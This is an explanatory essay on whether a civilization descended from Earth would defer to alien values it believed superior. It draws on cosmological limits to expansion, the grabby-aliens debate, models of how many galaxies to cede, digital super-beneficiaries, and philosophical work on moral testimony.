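# Would a civilization descended from Earth defer to alien values it believed superior?

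## Background: the reachable cosmos and who might hold it

Philosophers, economists and writers on advanced technology have all worked on parts of the question of whether, in the very long-term future, a civilization descended from Earth would defer to alien values. Deferring here means giving weight to another party's judgement or wishes because they are that party's, in a case where one would otherwise have acted differently. The question matters most for a civilization with a great deal to give up. Discussion therefore starts from an *optimizing civilization*, one that deliberately arranges the matter and energy it controls to bring about what it values, and supposes that it has spread over many galaxies.

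Nobody has yet found another civilization. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, October 2026) still counts Earth as the only confirmed case of life of any kind. In *Solar Hegemony*, the astronomer David Kipping (2025) reports that searches for alien technology have found no compelling evidence, but adds that astronomers have sampled only a tiny fraction of what they could, roughly a large bathtub of water compared with the oceans. Every estimate of where aliens might be is therefore an inference from one known inhabited planet and the lack of detections so far.

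### How much of the universe is in reach

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Gravity holds the Milky Way together with 54 other galaxies in what astronomers call the Local Group. Every galaxy outside that group is receding from us, and the farther ones recede faster. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, worked out what this means for travel. The stretching of space is expressed by a scale factor, a(t), which equals 1 today. On the standard cosmological model a(t) will come to grow exponentially, with lengths doubling every 12 billion years. A light ray leaving Earth now will pass galaxies at an ever slower rate, because the gaps ahead of it keep widening. If one measures distance by where the galaxies lie today, the total distance the ray will ever cover is

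r = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to infinity.

With a(t) growing exponentially, that integral is finite and comes to 16.5 billion light-years. Ord also reaches this figure by subtraction. Light released at the Big Bang could cover 62.9 billion light-years in all of time, and it has already covered 46.4 billion.

About 20 billion galaxies lie inside that sphere, less than 5 percent of those now observable. This is a rough count. Ord calculated 17.5 billion from a 2016 estimate of galaxy density and rounded up, and a census that detected more faint galaxies would raise the figure. It is also an upper limit on the *reachable cosmos*, the galaxies that something leaving Earth could still get to, since no ship travels as fast as light. A ship averaging some fraction of light speed can cover only that fraction of the distance, so the volume it can reach falls with the cube of its speed. At a tenth of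 light speed, a thousandth of the matter is within range. Lukas Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, considers 80 percent of light speed plausible for most spacefaring civilizations, relying on calculations that Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg published in 2013. At that speed, about half of Ord's total, or ten billion galaxies, would be within range.

The reachable cosmos shrinks by about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion. Waiting a million years would put 0.02 percent of it out of reach, 100 million years about 2 percent, and a billion years about 20 percent. After roughly 150 billion years, nothing beyond the Local Group would be reachable.

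All of this depends on dark energy, the unexplained component of the universe that drives its accelerating expansion. Physicists describe dark energy with a parameter, w, which equals −1 if dark energy is constant. When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10 percent of that value. If w turned out to be above −1/3, the expansion would stop accelerating and there would be no outer limit to travel. Ord points out that even then, a civilization would not have an endless domain to itself, because in a large enough universe it would eventually meet others, however rarely they arise.

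### Why early choices about aims might last

Ord divides the future into an era of connection, lasting about 150 billion years, and an era of isolation after it. During the first, neighbouring groups of galaxies can exchange messages hundreds of times, and a war or an ideology that starts in one place can spread to others. Afterwards, no group can affect any other. Ships that travel more than about 8.2 billion light-years from Earth lose contact sooner, since no signal from them can reach home, and seven-eighths of the affectable volume lies beyond that distance. So whoever sends out settlers has limited time to set their direction, and Ord lists this among the main tasks of the era of connection.

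Isolation prevents outsiders from correcting a settlement's values, but those values can still change from within. Ord treats such drift as a serious possibility. Over billions of years, the settlements' values could change so much that one might say new civilizations had replaced the old. He thinks it unclear whether that would be for better or worse, but expects that many civilizations would try to prevent it. Their success probably depends on two things that most writers on the subject take for granted at these timescales: *technological maturity*, the stage at which a civilization has most of the technology that physics allows, and *superintelligence*, a mind or system of minds far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. A civilization with both might be able to copy its aims from galaxy to galaxy with very little error, but nobody has evidence on whether it could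 also keep them stable for billions of years.

By Ord's arithmetic, a year spent thinking is worth the delay if it improves what the civilization goes on to do in each galaxy by one part in five billion. An Earth-descended civilization could therefore spend a million years deciding what it wants, including what it owes to anyone else, and lose almost nothing, unless others were already racing for the same galaxies.

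### When expanding civilizations would meet

The best-known attempt to model that race is "grabby aliens," by the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) defines a grabby civilization as one that expands in every direction at a steady speed, visibly alters the space it holds, and lasts until another such civilization displaces it.

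Hanson and colleagues start from the puzzle of why humans seem to have appeared so early in the universe's history. If life must pass several "hard steps" to produce a technological species, each of which would usually take much longer than its planet stays habitable, then the chance of completing them all by time T rises as T to the power n, where n is the number of steps. With six steps, doubling the available time multiplies the chance by 64. Small red stars burn for up to trillions of years, so if their planets can support life, nearly all advanced life should appear far in the future. For most of the parameter values Hanson and colleagues try, more than 99 percent of it would arrive after today.

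Their answer is that there is a deadline. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe and prevent newcomers from arising in the space they hold, then a species that finds itself in an empty-looking universe has to be early. The model needs three inputs:

- The power n comes from Earth's history. Hard steps should divide a planet's habitable period into roughly equal stretches. Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left out of 5.4 billion, which suggests about four steps; life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about twelve. After some adjustments Hanson and colleagues settle on 6, with 3 to 12 as the plausible range.
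- The rate at which grabby civilizations arise comes from treating our own date as a typical birth date for one.
- The speed of expansion comes from the fact that we see no altered regions. Slow expanders would show up as huge patches in the sky. Fast ones arrive soon after their own light does, so few observers ever get to see them coming. Hanson and colleagues infer a speed of more than half that of light.

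From these they estimate that grabby civilizations already hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. They also estimate that our descendants, if they expand, would meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Even the largest of those territories is well under one percent of the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's sphere, so on this picture an Earth-descended civilization would have neighbours on every side.

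The main criticism is that the result depends on how one reasons from one's own existence. Tristan Cook rebuilt and extended the model in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. Under the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist, he found it almost certain that there are many grabby civilizations in the region our descendants could affect. Under the self-sampling assumption, which treats us as a random draw from the observers that exist, he was about 85 percent confident that there are none. The second figure depends heavily on whether one thinks planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life, and anyone certain that they can should expect grabby civilizations in the region. Hanson has disputed one technical part of this analysis in a blog post, *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*.

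Kipping disputes the same step. In remarks that Hanson quotes in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, he objects that nobody knows the hard-steps model to be true, and that no experiment could refute a claim about aliens who travel too fast to be seen. He prefers the explanation that small red stars do not host observers. His own calculation, based on our living early and around a yellow star, favors that explanation over mere luck by a factor of about 1,600. Hanson and colleagues reply that this kind of explanation works only if advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's. They also calculate that with six hard steps humans would still fall within about the first tenth of arrivals even if no planet stayed habitable longer than 10 billion years. That is true but not very troubling, because one species in ten must arrive that early. Kipping's calculation leaves out the hard-steps power law,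 so it does not directly address Hanson's version of the puzzle. The estimate of 200 million to 2 billion years seems best read as conditional on red stars being habitable or on the self-indication assumption, and neither is settled.

The empty sky may also be weaker evidence than either side supposes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes a scenario in which machines spread without harvesting energy on the scale of whole galaxies, so astronomers would see little. Ord describes how a patient civilization could deliberately hide by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until light from that activity could no longer escape the region the civilization means to settle.

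### How much would go to others

Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, guesses more loosely that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light-years away. Aliens whose head start in years exceeded their distance in light-years would probably have reached us by now, so a civilization that began a billion years before ours is probably more than a billion light-years away. His guess is consistent with the grabby model. At the galaxy density that Hanson and colleagues use, a spherical territory of 100,000 galaxies would have a radius of a little over 200 million light-years, and one of 30 million galaxies would have a radius of about 1.5 billion light-years.

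Finnveden asks how much of the space that Earth could settle would be taken by others if we stayed at home, which is closer to the question at issue here. He begins with a very wide range of values for the fraction of Earth-like planets that ever produce an intergalactic civilization. About 17 million billion such planets were near enough and old enough that a civilization from one of them could have reached the Milky Way by now. None did, so the fraction is very unlikely to exceed one in a million billion. He then weights hypotheses by how many copies of us they contain, which raises the estimated fraction to nearly the highest value consistent with no civilization having arrived. Finally, he simulates how the resulting civilizations would spread at 80 percent of light speed.

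Finnveden estimates that, on average, other civilizations will already have settled 95 percent of the space Earth can reach by the time our ships arrive. Without us, aliens would eventually take about 64 percent of the remaining 5 percent (he rounds this to 70 in his summary), and the rest would stay empty. With other model settings, the alien share of that remainder ranges from about 50 to 80 percent. Finnveden has little confidence in his exact figure for how common civilizations are, but somewhat more in this share. He does not interpret the 95 percent as a plain probability, because he favours a decision theory that gives more weight to worlds with more copies of us, since our choice is made in all of them. Both interpretations lead to the same practical advice.

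Five percent of ten billion galaxies is still half a billion. But if Finnveden is right, someone else would otherwise have had most of the space an Earth-descended civilization claimed, so leaving a region alone would usually mean leaving it to them. If Cook's self-sampling result is right, the region would usually stay empty.

### Three situations

An Earth-descended civilization could come up against alien values in three positions, and the reasons for deferring are different in each.

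A civilization descended from Earth could meet an equal at a border, as in the grabby aliens model. If both had been expanding for hundreds of millions of years, both would presumably have reached technological maturity. Since physics limits technology, neither should have much better technology than the other, though one may hold far more galaxies. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether they would fight or keep a peaceful frontier, and what each might concede in bargaining is a separate question. They might have little time to prepare. Ord shows that a civilization expanding at half the speed of light becomes visible only once it has covered half the distance to the observer. The observer first sees it at its place of origin, and it then appears to cross the whole distance at light speed. The closer its true speed is to that of light, the shorter the warning.

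A civilization descended from Earth could surround a weaker species. Its frontier might pass over an inhabited planet, or intelligent life might evolve later in space it had already settled. Hanson and colleagues exclude species born inside another's territory from their definition of grabby, but they allow that such species may exist. In their model, if only one civilization in R expands, there are about R − 1 that never do for each one that does, and the expanders' territories eventually take in the places where those others arose. Even if R were only a hundred, far too low for us to expect another civilization in the history of our galaxy, an average territory would contain the homes of about a hundred species. Many of those species would have died out before anyone arrived. The expanding civilization could take whatever it liked from a survivor, and only its own values, or rules it had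 accepted from elsewhere, would hold it back.

An Earth-descended civilization might also know of another civilization only by inference. A civilization that starts out today from more than 33 billion light-years away can never affect anything that we could affect. Cosmologists nonetheless expect the pattern of galaxies to be much the same at that distance, so our descendants might become confident that such civilizations exist, and even form a view of what they want, without receiving any signal from them. These civilizations may make up part of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the cosmic host, the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. They could not threaten our descendants, send them anything, or correct their wrong guesses about what the distant civilizations want.

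## What deferring would consist of

Deference requires that another party's wishes or judgement count in themselves. In any of these three positions, a civilization descended from Earth might end up with fewer galaxies than it could have taken, or run some of them to suit somebody else, without having deferred. It might have sold the galaxies, given them up under threat, had no use for them, or changed its mind about what they were for.

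### Trade, threats, tolerance and persuasion

In a trade, each side gives something up for something it values by its own standards. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from the research group Forethought, gives the example of Annie, who cares most about recycling, and Bob, who cares most about litter. Bob starts recycling on condition that Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved, though neither has had to give any weight to the other's opinion.

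The terms of a bargain also tend to depend on each side's strength. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* points out that if two states both know the odds of a war between them, they should prefer to settle, on terms that roughly match each side's chance of winning. Anyone who knew the odds could predict those terms without knowing which state had the better values.

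A civilization that gives up a region because it fears attack is responding to the other side's weapons rather than its values. One test is whether it would still give way if the danger passed. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 response to Bostrom, similarly treats a rule as domination, not a norm, if it survives only because someone stronger can easily impose it.

Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, suggests building an AI that wants alien AIs to make some object that takes few resources to make, which he calls a cookie, and that would give them some influence over its own region in exchange. The AI would be trading, but the people who built it might be deferring, since one of Bostrom's reasons is that giving other civilizations' AIs some influence may be a nice thing to do for its own sake.

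Tolerance is harder to separate from deference. Soares imagines ant-like aliens who would gladly kill humans and are held back only by a treaty backed by force. He thinks humans could still be fond of these aliens and glad to live in a universe with such variety. Humans who left them alone for that reason would be acting on their own liking for variety, not on the aliens' wish to keep their stars.

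Someone persuaded by an argument would accept it even from an anonymous note. They defer when they rely on the source because the argument is incomplete or too hard to follow. Forethought compares the difficulty of following such arguments to that of explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. An argument that would change someone's view after millions of years of thought may not persuade them in the time available, unless they already want to defer to their more reflective selves. Two technologically mature civilizations could probably follow most of each other's arguments, so much of what looked like deference between them might be persuasion. Deference might be the only option with a dead civilization whose records contain its conclusions but not its reasons.

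### Five forms of deference

The least demanding form of deference is leaving alone what others already hold. Between equals, this may be self-interest rather than deference, since Soares expects that mature civilizations would have no easy way to destroy one another and would get more by negotiating than by fighting. A clearer case would be a civilization that has surrounded an inhabited planet but leaves it alone because the inhabitants want to keep it.

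A civilization goes further if it cedes a region, leaving to another civilization what it holds or could take. Ceding requires a recipient, so giving up galaxies that nobody else will ever reach would only leave them empty. Ceding distant galaxies may be permanent, since they eventually pass out of reach.

A civilization could instead keep its regions and give others votes in decisions that affect them all. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024) lists some ways to allocate votes: one for each person, civilization, joule of free energy or unit of computation, or extra votes for civilizations that are older or more powerful or that have certain kinds of preferences. Between two civilizations, one with three times the other's energy would have 75 percent of the votes if they were allocated by energy, but 50 percent if each civilization had one vote. Under the grabby aliens model, Ord's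 sphere would contain at least several hundred civilizations, so with one vote each, none would have even 1 percent. Bostrom argues that a newcomer should not insist on the scheme it finds fairest, which would mean letting others decide how much its own votes count.

Serving alien values within one's own regions is even more demanding. Bostrom's 2014 paper describes an AI that would copy the structures it thinks alien AIs build, or follow the instructions they would have given it if asked. Simply adopting the aliens' values can fail to serve them. If every alien mind wants high reward for itself, as in one of Bostrom's examples, a civilization that adopts the same wish will seek high reward for itself and do nothing for them. To serve them, it would have to want *them* to get the reward. A civilization may have to give up little of what it values, though, if one structure satisfies both sets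 of values. Bostrom imagines someone who wants the world to contain duck-like things but is unsure whether that means walking like a duck or quacking like one. An AI could make things that do both reasonably well. Serving alien values is the main way to defer to a civilization that is dead or too far away to contact, since such a civilization can't receive galaxies or cast votes.

In the most extreme case, a civilization could curtail or end itself because others would prefer it gone. Bostrom's limiting case is a superintelligence, built on Earth and aligned with the cosmic host, that would shut itself down if it estimated that the host preferred that it not exist. He argues that its estimate would be more reliable than ours, and that its willingness to shut down would greatly limit how bad creating it could be for the host. But a civilization that ended itself because of a wrong estimate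 could not correct the mistake.

This order is rough, because the size of a concession matters as well as its kind. A civilization that gives up nine-tenths of its galaxies sacrifices more than one that serves alien values in a single galaxy.

### The train, the guest and the immigrant

Bostrom gives three everyday examples of people who may have moral reason to go along with others. A passenger shares a train sleeping compartment with several people who have all asked to keep the window open, and is strong enough to close it anyway. A guest follows the rules of the house, even if they seem odd and misguided. A new immigrant obeys the law, including laws that the immigrant thinks mildly harmful, had no part in making, and could break without anyone finding out.

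All three fit the definition, and their details make other explanations weak. The passenger is too strong to be acting out of fear, and the immigrant is certain of getting away with breaking the law. The guest who finds a rule misguided has not been persuaded by it. Trade is harder to rule out, because the passenger may want some consideration from the others later in the night, and the immigrant gets courts, roads and safety from the country whose laws they obey. But most people would probably say that the passenger should still leave the window open during the last ten minutes of the journey, with nothing more to gain from anyone.

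However, nobody in these examples thinks the other side's values are superior. The passenger just prefers a closed window, the guest thinks the rule is misguided, and the immigrant thinks the law does some harm. They give weight to other people's wishes because those people are more numerous, own the house or belong to the country. A civilization that gave up galaxies because it thought another's values were better would be giving weight to the other's judgement, and would have that reason to give them up even if the other had never asked for anything.

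The guest and the immigrant also sacrifice little. The guest has a home to go back to, and the immigrant can do as they like in most of life. So the examples make it plausible that a strong party can have reason to defer, but they are little help in deciding how much of a universe it should give up.

### How much to cede

A simple model shows what that would depend on. Suppose that a civilization counts a galaxy as worth 1 if it uses the galaxy for its own ends, and expects the galaxy to be worth *a* if it cedes it to aliens. Both numbers stand for how good the civilization takes the result to be, whatever "good" turns out to mean. If it cedes a fraction *f* of its galaxies, and each galaxy counts as much as the one before, the total is

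(1 − f) + af = 1 + (a − 1)f.

The total rises with *f* if *a* is above 1 and falls if *a* is below 1, so the civilization should cede either everything or nothing. Suppose it thinks a galaxy under alien values has a 30 percent chance of being worth 3 and would otherwise be worth 0.05. Then *a* is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.935, and it should cede nothing. At 40 percent, *a* is 1.23, and it should cede everything. The threshold is about 32 percent, so a slight change in confidence could decide what happens to billions of galaxies.

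One way to avoid this is to suppose that added galaxies matter less and less, separately for each set of values. With square roots as the example, the total becomes

√(1 − f) + a√f.

This is greatest where √f = a√(1 − f), which gives f = a²/(1 + a²). The civilization should then cede about 47 percent of its galaxies in the first case and 60 percent in the second. It should cede something however little it thinks of alien values, and with *a* at 0.1 it gives up 1 percent. That is partly an artefact of the square root, which makes the first small share of anything very valuable for its size.

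The result also depends on treating human and alien achievements as separate goods, each worth having some of. If a civilization instead added all the value together and took the square root of the total, it would divide its galaxies only to reduce risk. It would cede none at 30 percent and about a quarter of them at 40 percent.

The philosopher Harry Lloyd defends an alternative in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. He describes a donor who is 60 percent confident in a moral theory that favours global health charities and 40 percent confident in one that favours future generations. Under each theory, a dollar given to the favoured cause does five times as much good as a dollar given to the other. To maximize expected value, she would have to give all her money to global health. Lloyd finds a 60–40 split more plausible, and he builds a theory of moral uncertainty that supports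 it. A civilization that divided its galaxies this way would cede 30 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the second.

| How the civilization decides | Ceded at 30% confidence | Ceded at 40% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up value galaxy by galaxy | nothing | everything |
| Square root of the total | nothing | 25% |
| In proportion to confidence, following Lloyd | 30% | 40% |
| Separate square roots for each set of values | 47% | 60% |

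Lloyd's donor knows exactly what each donation would achieve and is unsure only about which moral theory is right. Lloyd grants that splitting one's money in proportion to ordinary factual doubts looks more like a bias than good reasoning. A civilization considering aliens might be unsure both whether their values were better and what they would do with a galaxy, but the case for a proportional split applies only to the doubt about values.

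The model makes several simplifications that could change the answer. It assumes that even the worst alien use of a galaxy is slightly better than leaving it empty. If the bad case were worth −2 because the aliens would fill the galaxy with suffering, *a* would be zero at 40 percent confidence, and a civilization following any rule in the table except the proportional split would keep everything. The model also leaves out galaxies that serve both sets of values at once, as well as numbers, ownership and membership, which were the passenger's, the guest's and the immigrant's reasons for deferring.

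The model's most important omission may be time, because the civilization has to decide at once. Suppose it could first find out whether alien values were worth 3 or 0.05, and cede only if they were worth 3. At 30 percent confidence, it could expect 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 per galaxy, compared with at most 1 if it decided immediately. It would lose very few galaxies even by waiting a million years, so if investigation had any real chance of settling the question, the civilization should investigate before acting on any row of the table.

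### Soares's three-to-one case

Soares considers what humans should do if their region turned out to be three times as large and rich as that of their alien neighbours. He would probably refuse to give the aliens a third of it, which would make the two regions equal. He thinks humanity cares a great deal about fairness, and that wanting aliens to have their just fraction of the universe may be one of its basic values, but he expects the gift would usually destroy more value than the added fairness was worth. He judges this by a cosmopolitan standard, which also counts what is good for the aliens. Even by that standard, he expects most of the value in a universe shared with his ant-like aliens to come from the humans and from dealings between the two species.

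The same model shows how far this depends on thinking human values better. Again, *a* is the worth of a region controlled by aliens. The gift changes the total from 3 + a to 2 + 2a, a loss of 1 − a. If *a* were 0.1, humans would give up 0.9 out of 3.1, or 29 percent of all the value in the two regions. If *a* were 1, the total would stay the same, and any concern for equality would be enough to justify the gift. With separate square roots, equalizing becomes worthwhile once *a* passes about 0.77, even if fairness is given no weight.

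Soares guesses that a region run on a random alien species' considered values would be worth less than a human one by a large factor, so he would refuse on either version. But his argument doesn't justify refusal by a civilization that has come to believe the aliens' values are superior. With *a* above 1, the same reasoning favours giving up the third and, if value is linear, the rest as well.

He allows one exception, for a bargain made across possible worlds, but guesses that in practice each side would keep what it could get in its own world. He also would not change his values to suit the aliens. If they were about to wipe out a young and defenceless species in their own region, he would bargain for that species' survival, but he would not make himself care less about it as a compromise.

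### Are human values easy to satisfy?

Diminishing returns made a large difference in the model, so it matters whether human values have them. Values are *resource-satiable* if each added galaxy matters less than the one before. Bostrom thinks human values are quite satiable, because we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of 100. Someone with linear values would be indifferent between the two options, since the expected number of galaxies is the same.

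Most people probably do prefer one certain galaxy to a 1 percent chance of 100, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The gamble has a 99 percent chance of leaving them with nothing, so their choice mainly reflects how much they want a first galaxy. A civilization deciding whether to cede galaxies already has many. Someone who values galaxies by the square root of their number would, starting with none, value the certain galaxy ten times as much as the gamble. Starting with 1,000, they would value it only about 2 percent more.

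In his 2014 paper, Bostrom wrote more carefully that *some parts* of human values are highly satiable. He named hedonistic utilitarianism as an exception, since on that theory one more happy mind adds the same value whether there are already ten or ten billion.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* surveys moral theories more broadly and finds few that are satiable in practice. On a linear theory, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Even a theory that caps the value of the universe as a whole is linear for practical purposes if the universe contains vast numbers of other civilizations. Anything Earth's descendants do would then change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is almost straight over so short a stretch.

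Limiting the value of the difference that humanity makes would avoid this problem, if the limit were low enough for one good solar system to reach most of it. Forethought thinks it more natural for such a theory to add up good and bad things separately. Then a single star system's worth of something bad, among some 10²² stars, could remove more than half of the achievable value. A civilization with these values would lose little by ceding galaxies to aliens, but it would have to care intensely about what the aliens did in them. If the theory instead offsets good against bad before applying the limit, the problem is that adding one pleasant solar system would create a mostly great future even if it contained a million galaxies of horrors, exactly balanced by good elsewhere.

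Linear theories have severe problems too. Forethought's *The Saturation View*, a draft on population ethics, objects that total utilitarianism would rank a billion galaxies of bliss below a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering, provided that enough lives barely worth living came with the suffering. Our descendants might therefore not adopt a linear theory. But even if their values were satiable, they would give up little by ceding galaxies they had no use for, so doing so would barely count as deferring.

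*Stratified Utopia* contrasts mundane values, such as weekend parties, the admiration of one's peers and raising children, with exotic ones, such as maximizing total wellbeing. Most people seem to have both kinds. The paper considers a future in which the resources near Earth are used to satisfy mundane values and the distant galaxies are used to satisfy exotic ones. If satisfying the mundane values took no more than the Milky Way, nearly all of the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's sphere could go to the exotic ones, which are harder to satisfy.

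The wants that remain once all others are satisfied may not be generous. *Convergence and Compromise* mentions people who might want galaxies as collector's items, or more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has. It also notes that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. Their ordinary wants must have been satisfied long ago. If they are a guide to the future, aliens with a claim to a distant galaxy would be competing with our descendants' insatiable wants.

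## What would make alien values superior, and how anyone could tell

The ceding model depended on *a*, the worth of a galaxy under alien control, but did not specify who decides what counts as worth. A civilization that thinks alien values are superior thinks *a* is above 1. But people can mean at least four things by "superior", and each gives a civilization reason to do something different.

### Four meanings of "superior"

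Alien values might be better by our descendants' own considered standards, the ones they would keep after careful thought informed by the relevant facts. Suppose our descendants care above all about preventing suffering, and meet aliens who care about it more consistently and have noticed kinds of suffering that nobody from Earth had thought of. Because of what they already value, our descendants would have reason to copy the aliens, and perhaps to cede regions that the aliens would run better.

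Alien values might instead be closer to moral truths that hold for everyone. Tim Mulgan's *The ethics of ET* describes a view on which facts about value do not depend on any culture or on human nature, and any sufficiently sophisticated moral agent would perceive them and act on them. Most moral philosophers reject this view, though Mulgan thinks it is gaining respectability. If aliens knew such truths better, our descendants would have reason to change their beliefs and how they used every galaxy they held. But they would have no special reason to cede any, because the same truths about how galaxies ought to be used would apply no matter who held them.

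Aliens might also have reflected for longer, or with better information. Bostrom (2022), in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, measures this by "extrapolation distance", roughly how far one has to idealize a community's actual habits of praise and blame to arrive at its norms. The distance is short if people stop condemning someone after learning that they had a fact wrong. It is very long if they would first have to reflect for a million years, learn every non-moral fact and become much smarter. Bostrom suggests that advanced civilizations may actually have done the long reflection that humans can only imagine. If our descendants' own reflection would lead to the same conclusions, the aliens' conclusions would matter to them as a preview of their own future opinions. If reflection leads different species to different conclusions, the aliens' conclusions would show only where their own starting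 points lead.

Finally, aliens might be capable of much greater welfare. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose by it, so utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) calls a being a *super-beneficiary* if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. A *super-patient* is a being whose interests count for more than a human's because it has higher moral status. Philosophers disagree about whether such a being could exist.

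Shulman and Bostrom argue that minds running on computers could become super-beneficiaries. They might think thousands of times faster than humans and so fit thousands of years of experience into a single year. They might also need less energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Their pleasures might also be stronger than any human pleasure. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal matters nearly as much, so natural selection probably favoured pains more intense than any pleasure. Engineers could give digital minds pleasures as intense as those pains.

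A great capacity for welfare does not make a being's values superior. A super-beneficiary could be petty or cruel and still have a strong claim to resources. Our descendants would have reason to give it some, or to let it keep what it had, but no reason to adopt its values. It might not even need much. Shulman and Bostrom mention a mind that wants only that at least fourteen stars exist.

They also show how little each side could lose by compromising. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99 percent of all resources and humans got 0.01 percent, a total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99 percent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think that, from an ordinary human perspective, it might be more than 90 percent as desirable as humans keeping everything. Of the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's sphere, humans would get two million.

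This supports sharing with beings who already exist, but gives much less support to ceding empty galaxies, because a technologically mature civilization could presumably build its own super-beneficiaries. Claims based on numbers have another problem, which is that aliens could get more galaxies by copying themselves if our descendants ceded them in proportion to numbers. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that a large enough crowd can outweigh humans even if no member benefits more than a human would, and that Shulman and Bostrom treat this as one way of being a super-beneficiary. Shulman and Bostrom think limits on copying could be fair, since human societies would probably restrict reproduction too if people could have a baby every few minutes.

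### A dilemma about deferring

Suppose our descendants suspect that alien values are truer, or that better reflection produced them. One can still argue that they would never have reason to defer on that ground:

1. To defer to the aliens is to give weight to their judgement because it is theirs.
2. Our descendants either can see for themselves that the alien values are better, or they cannot.
3. If they can see it, they can adopt the values on their own judgement. The aliens' judgement adds nothing, so they are not deferring.
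4. If they cannot see it, they have no ground for thinking the values better, and so no ground for deferring.
5. So the superiority of alien values never gives them a reason to defer.

Philosophers since Plato have had a similar worry about moral experts. Anyone who needs one seems not to know enough to pick one out.

The argument does not apply to super-beneficiaries, because one can discover that a creature feels intense pain without sharing its opinions. It applies only partly to values that are better by our descendants' own standards. People who agree with the aliens that suffering matters most might still have to trust them about which creatures suffer.

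Premise 3 also treats seeing that the aliens are right as all or nothing. Our descendants might see that the aliens were right about a hundred questions and have to trust them on the next. Premise 4 is the weakest, since in most subjects people have good grounds for trusting experts whose conclusions they can't check. A patient who can't assess a diagnosis can find out how the doctor's earlier patients did, and anyone can see whether it rained when the forecaster said it would. So premise 4 holds only if there is no similar way to check a track record in morality.

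### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Philosophers have debated this under the name of moral testimony. Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives the example of someone wondering whether it is permissible to eat meat. Nobody objects if they ask a friend whether animals can suffer and believe the answer. But if they ask whether eating meat is wrong and believe the answer without hearing any reasons, most philosophers find that odd. Sarah McGrath thinks any theory has to explain this oddness. It is especially puzzling for moral realists, who think there are moral facts, because relying on experts about other kinds of fact is normal.

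Hills argues that testimony can transmit moral knowledge but usually not moral understanding. To understand why something is wrong, a person must be able to explain it in their own words and work out what follows in similar but different cases. People acquire these abilities by practice. She also thinks an action has full moral worth only if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right does the right thing, but not for those reasons.

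She still allows for some deference. A temperate person would stop after one glass of wine, but someone who cannot stop at one should not try to do the same. Likewise, people with poor moral judgement may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Robert Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, goes further. If someone could learn a moral fact by deferring, and could not learn it otherwise without substantial sacrifice, perhaps they should almost always defer, even though learning it another way would have been better.

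If our descendants had many galaxies, they could spend a million years trying to understand the aliens' reasons and lose very little by waiting. At least when nothing irreversible was about to happen, they would have less excuse for acting on trust than a person deciding what to have for dinner, who cannot spend years on moral philosophy first.

David Enoch's *Moral Deference* defends deference more strongly, arguing that people ought to minimize their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. If our descendants had a 70 percent chance of being right about a moral question and the aliens had a 90 percent chance, following the aliens would cut the risk from 30 percent to 10. On Enoch's view, refusing to defer could then itself be wrong. He attributes the oddness of deference to moral emotions, which respond to the particular thing that is good or bad. Someone who feels compassion is moved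 by another person's pain, not by the abstract fact that ignoring it would be wrong. Our descendants could arrange a galaxy to suit alien values because they believed it was good, without caring about anything in it.

Enoch's argument requires some way of knowing that the aliens are more likely to be right. McGrath (2023) thinks that judging how reliable others are about morality typically requires doing substantive moral reasoning oneself. If so, premise 4 may be nearly true after all. Hills replies that an expert needs to be right only about the question at hand, not about everything. She adds that doubts about other people's reliability apply equally to one's own.

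A case from the philosopher Karen Jones, which Hills discusses, shows how someone might know enough to defer to others but too little to judge alone. Peter is committed to opposing sexism and can recognize blatant examples. He sometimes sees subtler ones when women explain them to him, but he is bad at spotting new ones himself. Jones thinks that Peter should trust the women even when he can't see their reasons. He has checked their judgement in cases where his own was good enough, so he can trust it in cases where his own isn't.

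Our descendants could do something similar with alien values. Suppose the aliens' records contain twenty moral conclusions that our descendants reject at first. They think about each question for thousands of years without reading the aliens' arguments, and come to agree with eighteen of the conclusions. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a chance from a short record by adding one success and one failure to the count. It gives a 19 in 22 chance, or about 86 percent, that they would come to agree with the next conclusion. They would then have a reason to accept it now, before they could see why it was true.

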